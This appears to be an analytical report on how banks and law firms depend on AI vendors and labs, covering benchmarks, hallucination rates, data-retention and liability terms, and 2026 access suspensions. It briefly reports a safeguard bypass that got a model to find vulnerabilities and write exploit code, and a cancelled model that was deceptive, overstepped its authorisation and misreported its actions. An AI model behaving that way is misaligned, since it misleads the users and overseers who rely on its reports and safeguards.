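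Vals AI did compare AI with lawyers in an earlier test of legal research, published in October 2025. Evaluators from law firms and universities graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. ChatGPT and three specialist products were more accurate than the lawyers, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI found that scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving several jurisdictions. The test covered short research questions rather than complete pieces of work, and the leading vendors were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. The results are therefore weak evidence about the products most large firms are likely to buy.

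A vendor's content and search tools can matter as much as a newer model. Astra for Law correctly answered 54 percent of 200 private research questions from Vals AI, compared with 38.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search, according to Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US*. OpenAI ran the comparison itself. The legal version also had tailored instructions, so the search index may not account for all of the improvement.

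Outside law, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results in September for GDP.pdf, a test built by the data company Surge AI. Models answer questions about 100 professional documents from ten fields. Some questions require combining a table, a footnote and an exclusion clause from different pages. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 33.2 percent of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 26.2 percent. As in the legal tests, even the best models usually left something out.

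### How often models guess

A confident wrong answer can be harder to catch than an omission, which can be found with a checklist, and models differ widely in how often they give one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests models on factual questions in fields that include law, business and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. In the autumn of 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for OpenAI's previous model.

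The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 51 percent doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. Suppose three models have the same accuracy, each answering 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, a model with a rate of 92 percent answers 37 wrongly, and one with a rate of 51 percent answers about 20 wrongly. A model with a rate of 4 percent answers one or two wrongly and declines to answer most of the others. A lawyer or an investigator can safely rely on only the third model to indicate when it can't answer.

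In many products the vendor picks the model, so the customer has to accept that model's guessing rate. Harvey lets eligible clients choose their model, but FIS hasn't said which version of Claude its agent uses. If a vendor switched between two models as different as OpenAI's last two, the number of invented answers could nearly halve or double without any visible change in the product.

However, the test measures what a model remembers, while a vendor's agent usually looks things up. When Artificial Analysis gave models the source documents in its legal test, GPT-6 Astra produced only about three material hallucinations per 100 tasks, despite its high guessing rate, while Claude Fable 5.2 produced 75. Customers therefore need figures on how the finished product performs when searching their own records, especially when the search finds nothing.

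### What a saved hour is worth

Vendors usually count the time that an agent saves in producing a piece of work. The customer also has to count the time its staff spend checking the work, redoing bad files and dealing with errors that get through:

*net time saved = old working time − (checking + redoing + dealing with missed errors)*

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A bank has 100 investigations that would each take four hours by hand, or 400 hours in total. An agent prepares all 100 files, and 12 contain a serious error that an investigator working by hand would have avoided. If a checker catches an error, redoing the file takes two hours. If the checker misses it, the bank later needs 40 hours to reopen the case and explain it to an examiner. Checking each file for 45 minutes catches ten of the 12 errors, while checking each for 15 minutes catches four.

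| Illustrative hours for 100 cases | By hand | Agent, 45-minute check | Agent, 15-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating or checking | 400 | 75 | 25 |
| Redoing files with caught errors | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Dealing with missed errors | 0 | 80 | 320 |
| Total | 400 | 175 | 353 |
| Net hours saved | | 225 | 47 |

The quick check takes 25 hours instead of 75, but it misses six more errors, and dealing with those takes up most of the 50 hours saved. If each missed error took more than about 46 hours to deal with, the bank with the quick check would be better off without the agent. With the careful check, the agent would still save time until each missed error took more than about 150 hours. These figures don't include any fine, or harm to a customer whom the bank wrongly reported.

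The result depends mainly on how many errors the checkers miss, which can't be worked out from a vendor's projection of time saved. A bank could estimate that number during a pilot by having a second investigator redo a random sample of the agent's cases without seeing the agent's files.

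## What do customers come to depend on?

A bank that finds an agent worth the time spent checking its work will use the agent for more investigations. The bank then depends on the lab as well as the vendor, usually without a contract with the lab. The lab decides how long it keeps the data that passes through its model, and it can stop supplying that model, sometimes at very short notice. It may also sell a product that competes with the vendor's.

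### Covered Models and the 30-day copy

Companies that send confidential records to a model often negotiate zero data retention, an agreement that the lab will not store their inputs and outputs after processing them. Anthropic began making an exception to these agreements on June 9, 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its Service Specific Terms let it designate a model as a "Covered Model". Customers that use a Covered Model agree that Anthropic may retain their inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if they have a zero data retention agreement.

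Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models as of November 2026: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Only approved partners can use Mythos, so for most vendors the rule concerns Fable. Customers' existing terms still apply to every other Claude model, including the Opus line. A vendor can therefore keep zero retention if it does without Anthropic's most capable models.

Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days and then deletes it automatically, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the data longer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that it keeps the data because some attacks don't show up in any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a monitoring system can recognise the pattern only by comparing the requests. Automated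 systems scan the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic does not train on this data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

Who holds the copy depends on how the vendor buys the model. Amazon or Google holds it if the vendor uses Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, and Anthropic holds it if the vendor buys directly from Anthropic. If FIS's agent ran on Fable, Anthropic or a cloud company would by default keep a copy for a month, which is hard to reconcile with FIS's promise to keep banks' data within infrastructure that FIS controls.

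The "Customer" that agrees to these terms is the vendor. A vendor that moves its agent from Opus to Fable has to switch on data retention in its own settings, so it will almost certainly know about the change. Its clients may notice only that the agent has improved. If a law firm had assured a client that no outside company stores the client's documents, that assurance could become false even though the firm changed nothing.

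Anthropic is introducing a way around the problem, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026. It keeps the automated monitoring but lets the customer store the data in cloud infrastructure under its own control. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, though only for their "own internal business applications". An agent that a vendor sells to banks doesn't seem to qualify. Anthropic adds that vendors of certain products built on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic, and that it may withdraw the whole arrangement. A bank would have to ask its vendor whether it has such terms. It should also ask who will control the storage under the new system, since "the customer" may again be the vendor.

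### Permission to train

Anthropic's ordinary contract prohibits training on customer content. Unlike the retention rule, the programme that allows such training applies only if somebody turns on a setting called Development Partner Mode. Anthropic may then use whatever the customer submits "in connection with Anthropic's products and services", with training as only one example. The wording is broad enough to cover, say, studying a vendor's prompts to improve one of Anthropic's own legal or financial tools.

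A vendor can give either permission without the other. If it runs Fable with the setting off, Anthropic still keeps a copy for 30 days for safety work. A vendor that runs Opus with the setting on supplies training data even if its product contains no Covered Model. The training permission is more serious for a bank, because deleting a record later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

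A vendor with regulated clients has good reasons to leave the setting off, and nothing suggests that FIS or Thomson Reuters has turned it on. But the bank can't see the setting, so any promise from the vendor should also cover later changes to it.

### Lost and delayed access in 2026

Between June and November 2026, four decisions by governments or labs cut off or held up access to leading models.

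| Model or product | Who lost what | For how long | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All users worldwide lost both models | June 12 to July 1; some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after June 26 | Older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, or another lab's models |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside a group of about 20 companies had to wait for a new model | From June 26 for about two weeks | GPT-5.5 |
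| OpenAI models in Cursor | Cursor was to lose its direct supply, and it gets no new models | Notice on August 28, proposed cutoff on November 12, no end date | Other labs' models, or a user's own OpenAI account |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody lost a model in use; buyers lost an upgrade due in October | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 | GPT-6 Astra |

The order restricted foreigners' access to Fable and a second model, but American customers lost both models too. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which imposes an export licence requirement on one named company. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter arrived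 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, three days after the models' release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Buying through a cloud company did not protect customers from losing access. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

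The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, called the model that returned on July 1 "even touchier than before", and some programmers found it less useful than the one that had disappeared.

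The suspension did little damage to the vendors this report covers. Few legal organisations had started using Fable in live work, and most legal products ran on more widely available models, according to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk*. Steptoe thought it very unlikely that CoCounsel ran on Fable, given the price. The episode is good evidence that a model can become unavailable in an evening, but much weaker evidence of how much that harms customers, because few had had time to come to depend on Fable.

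Customers outside the United States have more reason to worry. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Who pulls the plug* that the US government can cut off every foreign user on its own authority, with no transition period. It is still uncertain whether export law reaches this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply.

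### GPT-5.6 and the list of 20

During the GPT-5.6 delay, only some vendors had the new model, though no one lost anything they already had. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each participant. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits, but a White House official denied that it had ever granted permission, since a June 2 executive order bars mandatory licensing of model releases.

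Whether the government or OpenAI chose the group matters to a vendor that was left out, because it determines whether the vendor could try to persuade officials to add it or had to rely on its relationship with OpenAI. The published statements don't settle who chose. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, saying in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW that it shouldn't become "the long-term default".

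The two episodes also overlapped from June 26 to June 30, when most buyers could get neither Anthropic's newest general model nor OpenAI's. A vendor that planned to replace one lab's best model with the other's in an emergency would have had to use older models instead.

### Cursor's change of owner

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several labs' models. SpaceX, which also owns the AI lab xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that its contract allowed it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but said at once that Cursor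 would get no future models. Cursor therefore lost the early access to new models that a close partner normally gets, well before it lost the models it already had.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, and that the two companies were talking. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* lists several substitutes. Programmers can enter their own OpenAI API key, reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, or use OpenAI's own extensions alongside Cursor.

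A vendor that got 95 percent of its traffic from OpenAI would have been in far more trouble. Cursor's substitutes also suit a bank less well than a programmer, who can paste in an API key in a minute. To use its own key, a bank would have to sign a contract with the lab and take over the bill, and the vendor would have to rebuild its product to accept the bank's account. The bank would at least become the "Customer" in the lab's terms.

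Industry software vendors are sometimes sold. Thomson Reuters, for example, got CoCounsel by buying Casetext, which had built it with an outside lab's model. If a vendor's contract with its lab has a change-of-control clause, which can let the lab end the contract when the vendor is sold, the vendor's clients could lose the model because of a sale they had no say in. They would usually learn of the clause only if the vendor told them.

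### An upgrade that never came

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the model was less lazy than its predecessor in internal tests. But Jain said it didn't meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported higher levels of deception, including cases in which the model did not accurately disclose its actions.

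These faults would be especially bad in an agent that does professional work. An investigator who reads that the agent checked a customer's earlier alerts will probably believe it, and a false report of that kind makes the log unreliable, even though the log is supposed to make the agent safe to use. Customers were better off without the model, but the cancellation hurt any vendor that had promised its clients an October upgrade. Such a vendor had to wait until November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, "nearly two months" after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A vendor with early access is more tempted to make such promises, because it knows what is coming before the lab has decided to sell it.

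Ordinary model retirements get less attention than these events but happen far more often. On January 13, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, from its Copilot coding assistant on February 17. It named a replacement for each and told users to update their workflows. Five weeks is plenty of time for a programmer to pick another model from a menu, but it would be tight for a bank that had to retest its anti-money-laundering agent on old cases.

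### Project Glasswing

Some capabilities never go on general sale. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic sets these to block even requests that are probably innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities in code. Companies need to do this to find their own weak points before criminals do. Anthropic therefore gives Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive use through a trusted-access programme called Project Glasswing. Its members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

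The lab can take back the access that membership brings. Anthropic's clause on trusted-access programmes lets it suspend or end a programme, or one customer's access to it, "with notice, if any", as the programme's own terms specify. A government can interrupt access too, as the June order showed when Glasswing members lost Mythos along with everyone else. On June 26 the US government approved restoring it to a set of American organisations, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other members, in the US and abroad.

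FIS uses Mythos 5 to scan its own systems, separately from its commercial agents, so losing access would not affect its anti-money-laundering agent. Its clients would still be less protected, because FIS would have to search for flaws in the systems that hold their accounts using a weaker tool than some attackers might one day have. The scanning also carries a confidentiality risk. Mythos is a Covered Model, so by default Anthropic or a cloud company keeps the prompts for 30 days, and these prompts presumably contain FIS's code and the flaws found in it.

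A bank can reasonably count Glasswing membership in a vendor's favour when assessing the vendor's security, but not when assessing whether the vendor's agent gets investigations right.

### A supplier that also competes

Legal software shares fell in early February 2026 after Anthropic presented a plug-in that could review contracts, the first of several such falls. Shares of Workday, Oracle and Palantir dropped on June 9, the day Fable 5 came out, as investors worried again that agents would undermine software sold by subscription, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Release Renewed Pressure on Enterprise Software Stocks, Valuations*. Many vendors charge for each employee who uses the product, so if one agent does the work of several employees, the vendor sells fewer subscriptions even if its software remains essential. The share prices reflect this fear but don't show whether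 any customer has left.

The labs have since gone further into their partners' markets. In law, OpenAI sells Astra for Law to the same lawyers as Harvey, a company it has invested in. In finance, one of Anthropic's ten templates is for screening new clients' identity documents, which is similar to the customer-onboarding agent that FIS plans to build with Anthropic's help. Judging by their published terms, the labs have moved less far into health. A hospital can sign up directly for Anthropic services that meet the requirements of HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, instead of going through a vendor such as Abridge.

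General models are also gaining skills that used to distinguish specialist products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes training the new Astra to follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting in its documents and spreadsheets. The same announcement gave a benchmark score for Astra for Law, so OpenAI's own legal product was running on the new model by launch day, when a rival vendor without early access would have been starting its tests.

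Still, there is a good case for seeing the lab as infrastructure. A lab gets paid for the volume its models process, whichever vendor wins the customer, and it gains little by driving away the vendors that bring it in. It also lacks much of what the vendors have. Anthropic can't offer Westlaw's case law without Thomson Reuters, and it doesn't run banks' core systems. In Claudeforce, its partnership with Salesforce, changes to customer records still go through Salesforce.

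Those who see the lab as a rival can point to how much it learns from its partners. The contracts limit fairly well what it can learn by reading a vendor's traffic, which is the usual worry. By default, Anthropic is not allowed to train on the data, and it keeps the 30-day copies for safety work. The lab learns more from people. Its engineers work inside the vendor and help design the agent, its early testers report which tasks fail, and its sales staff can see which kinds of product use the most processing. They can learn all this without opening a client's file, and a ban on training doesn't prevent the lab's product managers from noticing that a field such as legal research is profitable.

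OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor supports both readings. The research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI said it withdrew because of its experience of contract breaches by Elon Musk's companies, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke its terms. OpenAI also left programmers ways to keep using its models in Cursor, which it probably would not have done if its aim had been to cut off a rival. But programmers who use their own API key become OpenAI's direct customers, so the withdrawal favours Codex even if the motive was distrust, as it may well have been.

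A vendor is most exposed if its product consists mainly of good instructions and connections around an AI lab's model, since the lab can produce those too. It is safer if it owns records, legal content or a system that the customer can't easily remove. Customers can apply the same test when they choose a vendor. They may also gain from the competition, because a firm that can buy a similar tool directly from the lab can negotiate better when its vendor wants to raise the price.

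### What switching costs

In principle, replacing one model with another takes a few lines of code. Thomson Reuters calls itself "model agnostic", and Harvey already runs several labs' models. The parts around the model vary in how easily they can be moved. A connector that follows the open MCP standard will work with another lab's model. An agent that runs on Anthropic's Managed Agents service is harder to move because Anthropic's machines run its sessions and store its passwords and logs. The written instructions fall in between. They are plain text, but developers adjust them over months to suit one model, and a sentence that stops Claude from skipping a step may make GPT repeat it.

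Most of the expense is in testing whether the replacement is good enough. If a bank reruns 500 old investigations with GPT-6.2 Astra, each might take 200,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so each case costs $1.60 plus $0.40, and the test costs $1,000. If an investigator then spends 45 minutes on each file, the bank also needs 375 hours of skilled work. The case sizes are invented, but the model's bill would have to be many times larger to matter next to the wages.

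A vendor that keeps a good set of tests can spread this cost over all its clients. Thomson Reuters can test a new model on its lawyers' existing benchmark. FIS also has test procedures, which Anthropic helped write. A bank might want someone else to review them before FIS uses them to decide whether to replace Claude, although Anthropic's involvement doesn't make them biased.

### What a fallback can and can't do

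A fallback is a second model that takes over when the first is unavailable or, more commonly, refuses a request. When Fable refuses a request from a vendor's software, it returns the code that normally means success, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The word "refusal" appears in a separate field, so a program that checks only for errors would treat the refusal as a finished answer and could pass an empty summary to an investigator.

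When a safeguard blocks a request, the vendor can have Anthropic's system retry it on another Claude model, or retry it in its own code. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 5 and 5.5 switch to another model automatically. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that switching is off for companies that build on the models until they opt in. A bank therefore can't tell from its staff's experience with the Claude app how its vendor's agent will behave. Forrester warned of "silent model downgrades". The vendor receives a notice of each refusal and decides whether to tell the investigator that a weaker model wrote the file.

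After the June suspension, the research firm Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback and to choose their own based on the risk of the work. A weaker model is probably fine for summarizing a bank's own procedures, but if the task is to recommend whether to close a money-laundering alert, it may be better for the agent to stop and leave the case to an investigator.

Each kind of fallback also protects against only some of the ways to lose a model. A second Claude model was enough in June, when the order named only Fable and Mythos. An older GPT model would not have helped Cursor, because OpenAI was withdrawing every GPT model from it. Using another lab's model covers that case, but a British bank that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI still depends on an American company and on the US government. Access through a cloud company is an uncertain backup. Amazon cut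 off Fable as soon as Anthropic asked, but cloud access was one of the routes left open to Cursor's users, because OpenAI was ending one contract and was under no order to block the model itself.

Data terms can change when an agent falls back to another model. If an agent normally runs on Opus with zero retention and falls back to Fable, the lab or cloud company starts to keep a copy of the data. If it falls back to another lab's model, a bank's client records go to a company the bank may never have approved. A bank that wants a working fallback has to approve the second supplier in advance and have the vendor test the agent on it regularly, because each lab's next model will behave differently from the one tested last year.

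When no acceptable model is available, investigators have to do the work by hand, and they will do it badly if they haven't done it for two years. To count the agent's errors, a bank needs a second investigator to redo each case in a random sample without the agent. This would also keep some of its staff in practice.

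## What does the lab promise the vendor if the agent fails?

If an agent wrongly advises a bank to close a money-laundering alert, the bank will complain to the vendor, and the vendor may try to recover some of its loss from the lab. On the labs' standard terms, it would probably recover very little. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to protect vendors against copyright claims, with large exceptions. Neither promises that a model's answers will be right, and for most other failures both limit what they will pay to the vendor's last twelve months of fees. Under early access, the vendor loses nearly all of this protection.

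FIS and Thomson Reuters probably have private contracts with Anthropic. The standard terms bind smaller vendors that sign up online, and negotiations with larger vendors probably start from them.

### Which terms are in force

OpenAI's main contract with businesses is its Services Agreement. The current version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them. A May 2025 version is still on OpenAI's servers. The two seem to differ little on failures, because ConductAtlas also records the twelve-month cap, the bar on indirect damages and the copyright indemnity in the current version. The 2025 version is the source for the details below about OpenAI's warranty and the vendor's duties to OpenAI. OpenAI repeated the warranty word for word in an April 2026 contract for US government buyers, so it is probably still standard.

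OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, add rules for particular products and override the main agreement if the two conflict. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on June 17, 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by October 21, 2026. Anthropic's Service Specific Terms supplement them and contain the rules on data retention and training. The vendor is the "Customer" in all these documents.

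### Warranty and responsibility for outputs

A warranty is a promise about what the buyer will get, and a seller that breaks it can owe compensation. OpenAI warrants that its services will work, in all important respects, as described in its documentation, the technical manual developers use to learn how to send requests and what comes back. The vendor may have a claim if a model keeps breaking an answer format specified in the manual, but not if it overlooks a run of suspicious deposits, because no manual contains a promise that a model will notice them. OpenAI also expressly declines to guarantee that outputs are accurate or that it will correct defects.

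Anthropic doesn't even offer the documentation warranty. It warrants only that it is authorised to sign the contract and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules. It supplies the service and the outputs "as is", meaning the buyer accepts them with any faults.

Both labs make the vendor responsible for how it uses the outputs, including judging whether they are accurate enough for its purpose. Anthropic also requires the vendor to decide where a human should review outputs and to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. The vendor must give this warning even if it advertises dependable answers.

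OpenAI's terms now include a section on "dots and related agentic features", which makes whoever uses these features responsible for the features' actions, for setting limits and for reviewing what the features do. The section seems aimed at OpenAI's own agent products and may not cover an agent that a vendor builds on the model, but the general clause on outputs leaves the responsibility with that vendor anyway. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, so a vendor that sells to hospitals would find it hard to argue that OpenAI had promised a model fit for that work.

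### The twelve-month cap

When the vendor does have a claim, OpenAI limits its total liability for all claims under the agreement to what the vendor paid it in the twelve months before the event. If one fault in a model harms the work of 200 banks, the vendor can recover at most one year's payments for all of them combined. Anthropic also limits its liability to twelve months of fees.

The lab's liability cap is lowest when a product is new and faults are most likely, because the vendor has paid the lab little in fees by then. A vendor that started selling its agent last month has paid only for a year of testing and a few weeks of real use.

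Both labs also refuse to pay for indirect losses such as lost profits. When an agent fails badly, cancelled subscriptions may hurt the vendor more than the faulty output did, and Anthropic won't cover lost revenue, contracts or goodwill. It also excludes the cost of buying a substitute, so a vendor that has to switch quickly to another lab's model would probably have to pay for the switch.

OpenAI's liability cap and its bar on indirect losses do not apply in cases of gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or wilful misconduct. Anthropic makes an exception only for the indemnities. However, both companies' limits apply only as far as the law permits, and courts are often reluctant to let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing.

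If data leaks because OpenAI broke its promises on security or confidentiality, the vendor may claim lost profits. But the cap on OpenAI's total liability still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent, so the vendor can claim more kinds of loss, but the maximum it can recover stays the same.

Both labs send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Arbitration awards are usually confidential, so vendors may wait a long time for a public ruling on what any of these clauses means.

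### Copyright claims and the combination exclusion

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's costs when a third party brings a particular kind of claim against them. If a publisher sued a vendor because the vendor's research agent had reproduced pages of a legal treatise, then under the indemnity the lab would pay for the defence and any damages, and the twelve-month cap would not apply.

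OpenAI's main agreement covers claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property, and the OpenAI Service Terms extend this coverage to outputs. OpenAI also promises not to materially weaken the coverage of outputs without the vendor's written consent. Anthropic covers the service, its training data and the outputs, but only for "paid use", which may exclude tests a vendor runs on free credits.

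Both labs exclude combinations of their technology with other companies' products. This is awkward for industry software vendors, which sell such combinations. CoCounsel joins Claude to Westlaw, and the FIS agent joins it to a bank's records.

OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply "where" the output was modified, transformed or used together with products OpenAI doesn't provide. Taken literally, that wording doesn't require the combination to have caused the claim. Even if the publisher were complaining about text the model had memorised in training, OpenAI could still argue that the exclusion applies because the text reached the lawyer through the vendor's software.

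I doubt the literal reading would prevail. OpenAI makes this promise specifically to customers of its API, which software uses to send requests to a model, and output from an API nearly always passes through somebody else's software.

Judges and arbitrators tend to avoid reading an exclusion as always applying, because that would make the promise worthless. But OpenAI's lawyers could still argue for that reading, and a small vendor might settle because of it.

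Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the combination. Anthropic should cover the claim if Claude reproduced the treatise from its training, but not if the agent copied it from a database that the vendor had connected without a licence. If both happened, someone has to show which passages came from which source, and a record of what the agent has read, such as CoCounsel's citation ledger, might be valuable evidence. OpenAI uses the same "to the extent" wording in its indemnity for the service itself, but also excludes claims that would not have arisen without the vendor's application.

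A vendor therefore keeps reasonable protection against claims that the model itself copied something, and Anthropic's protection is clearer than OpenAI's. The vendor has little protection against claims about how its whole product handles other people's content.

The smaller exclusions could also apply to an ordinary vendor. OpenAI won't pay if the vendor or its users ignored a relevant filter or citation feature, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. The vendor could therefore lose its protection because of one careless lawyer at a client firm. Both labs exclude trademark claims over the use of outputs in trade, and Anthropic also excludes claims that someone used a patented invention described in an output.

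If OpenAI thinks an infringement claim against its service is likely, it can get the necessary rights or change the service. If neither is feasible, it may end the contract and refund unused prepayments, which would protect the vendor from that claim but leave it without a model.

None of this helps a vendor whose agent got an investigation wrong. A bank's complaint that the agent missed a money launderer is not an intellectual property claim, and neither lab's standard terms indemnify the vendor for it.

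### What the vendor owes the lab

The vendor also indemnifies the lab, and the indemnity OpenAI requires is much broader than the one it gives in return. Under the May 2025 text, the vendor must cover third-party claims related to its application, to customer content or to any use of the service that breaks the agreement. An agent that a vendor sells to banks is such an application. If an account holder sued OpenAI because the agent had wrongly marked her as suspicious, the vendor would have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages, even if the vendor had followed every rule. The cap would not limit the amount.

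Anthropic asks less of its vendor, which covers claims related to the data it submits and claims about use that breaks certain rules, but not every claim about its product. In banking, it may be hard to tell which claims the vendor covers, because the account holder's transactions are data that the vendor submitted. If her lawyers said the case was about a faulty recommendation, Anthropic's lawyers might respond that it was about her records.

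One of the rules forbids vendors to use Anthropic's services to build a competing product unless Anthropic has expressly approved it. The terms don't define "competing". Anthropic now offers its own legal tools and finance templates, so a legal research product might count as a competitor, though it plainly wasn't one when Anthropic sold only general models. A vendor in either field would be wise to get the approval in writing, since a breach could require it to indemnify Anthropic and give Anthropic a reason to suspend its access.

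### Suspension and changes to the service

OpenAI may suspend a vendor when the law requires it, when the vendor breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or when it needs to prevent or stop a security emergency. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to keep an emergency suspension narrow.

Anthropic's grounds for suspension are wider, and include a material rise in the cost of providing the service and the loss of a supplier that Anthropic depends on. A breach by "any User" is also enough, so misuse at one bank could in theory interrupt the agent at all the others. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. A vendor that lost Fable in June 2026 on these terms would have had no claim for the interruption. Anthropic can also end the contract without cause by giving 30 days' notice.

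A change to the service can do as much harm as a suspension. If an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI has to tell the vendor, which then has five business days to decide whether to leave. That is little time to retest an agent and find another model. A vendor that leaves may also owe the rest of any minimum spend it committed to, because OpenAI clearly waives this only when the customer terminates "for cause". An update that keeps every documented function but makes the agent worse at spotting money laundering might not count as a reduction at all.

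### What changes under early access

Under its Service Terms, OpenAI classes anything it offers on an "alpha, preview, early access, or beta basis" as a Beta Service. It supplies these services as is, excludes them from its indemnities, and gives no assurance that the vendor's content will be secure. According to the main agreement, Beta Services have not gone through the same security measures and audits as released services, and OpenAI has no liability for them. ConductAtlas' *No liability for Beta Services* (2026) confirms that this liability exclusion is in the current version of the agreement.

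Anthropic also excludes any duty to indemnify, and limits its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the vendor's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever is less. A vendor that pays Anthropic $5 million a year could recover up to $5 million if a released service failed and the failure breached the contract, but at most $1,000 if the service was in beta.

Google Cloud pays no damages, even for direct losses, to customers in its pre-release test programme who are outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland, including British vendors. Their only remedy is to leave the programme. For vendors inside the EEA and Switzerland, the ordinary limit on Google's liability still applies, but they too lose Google's indemnity. Vendors in both groups indemnify Google for claims arising from their use of the test product.

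| Terms | Promise about quality | Lab's copyright indemnity | Most the vendor can recover otherwise | Claims the vendor must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, released service | Matches the documentation | Yes, with exclusions | Twelve months' payments; no limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Its application, its content, use in breach |
| OpenAI, beta | None | None | Nothing | The same |
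| Anthropic, released service | None | Yes, with exclusions | Twelve months' fees | Its data, use in breach of certain rules |
| Anthropic, beta | None | None | The lesser of $1,000 and twelve months' fees | The same |
| Google Cloud, pre-release programme | None | None | Nothing; the ordinary cap in the EEA and Switzerland | Its use of the test product |

Early access reduces the labs' obligations to the vendor but not the vendor's obligations to the labs. For example, a vendor that tests an unreleased OpenAI model on a bank's live cases must still indemnify OpenAI if an account holder sues.

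Google goes further with some AI previews and restricts what vendors may build on them. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow only evaluation and testing by default and forbid customers from showing the output to third parties, so a vendor couldn't offer such a preview to a bank. But Google exempts many models on its agent platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and all paid generative previews, so the restriction mostly affects free previews.

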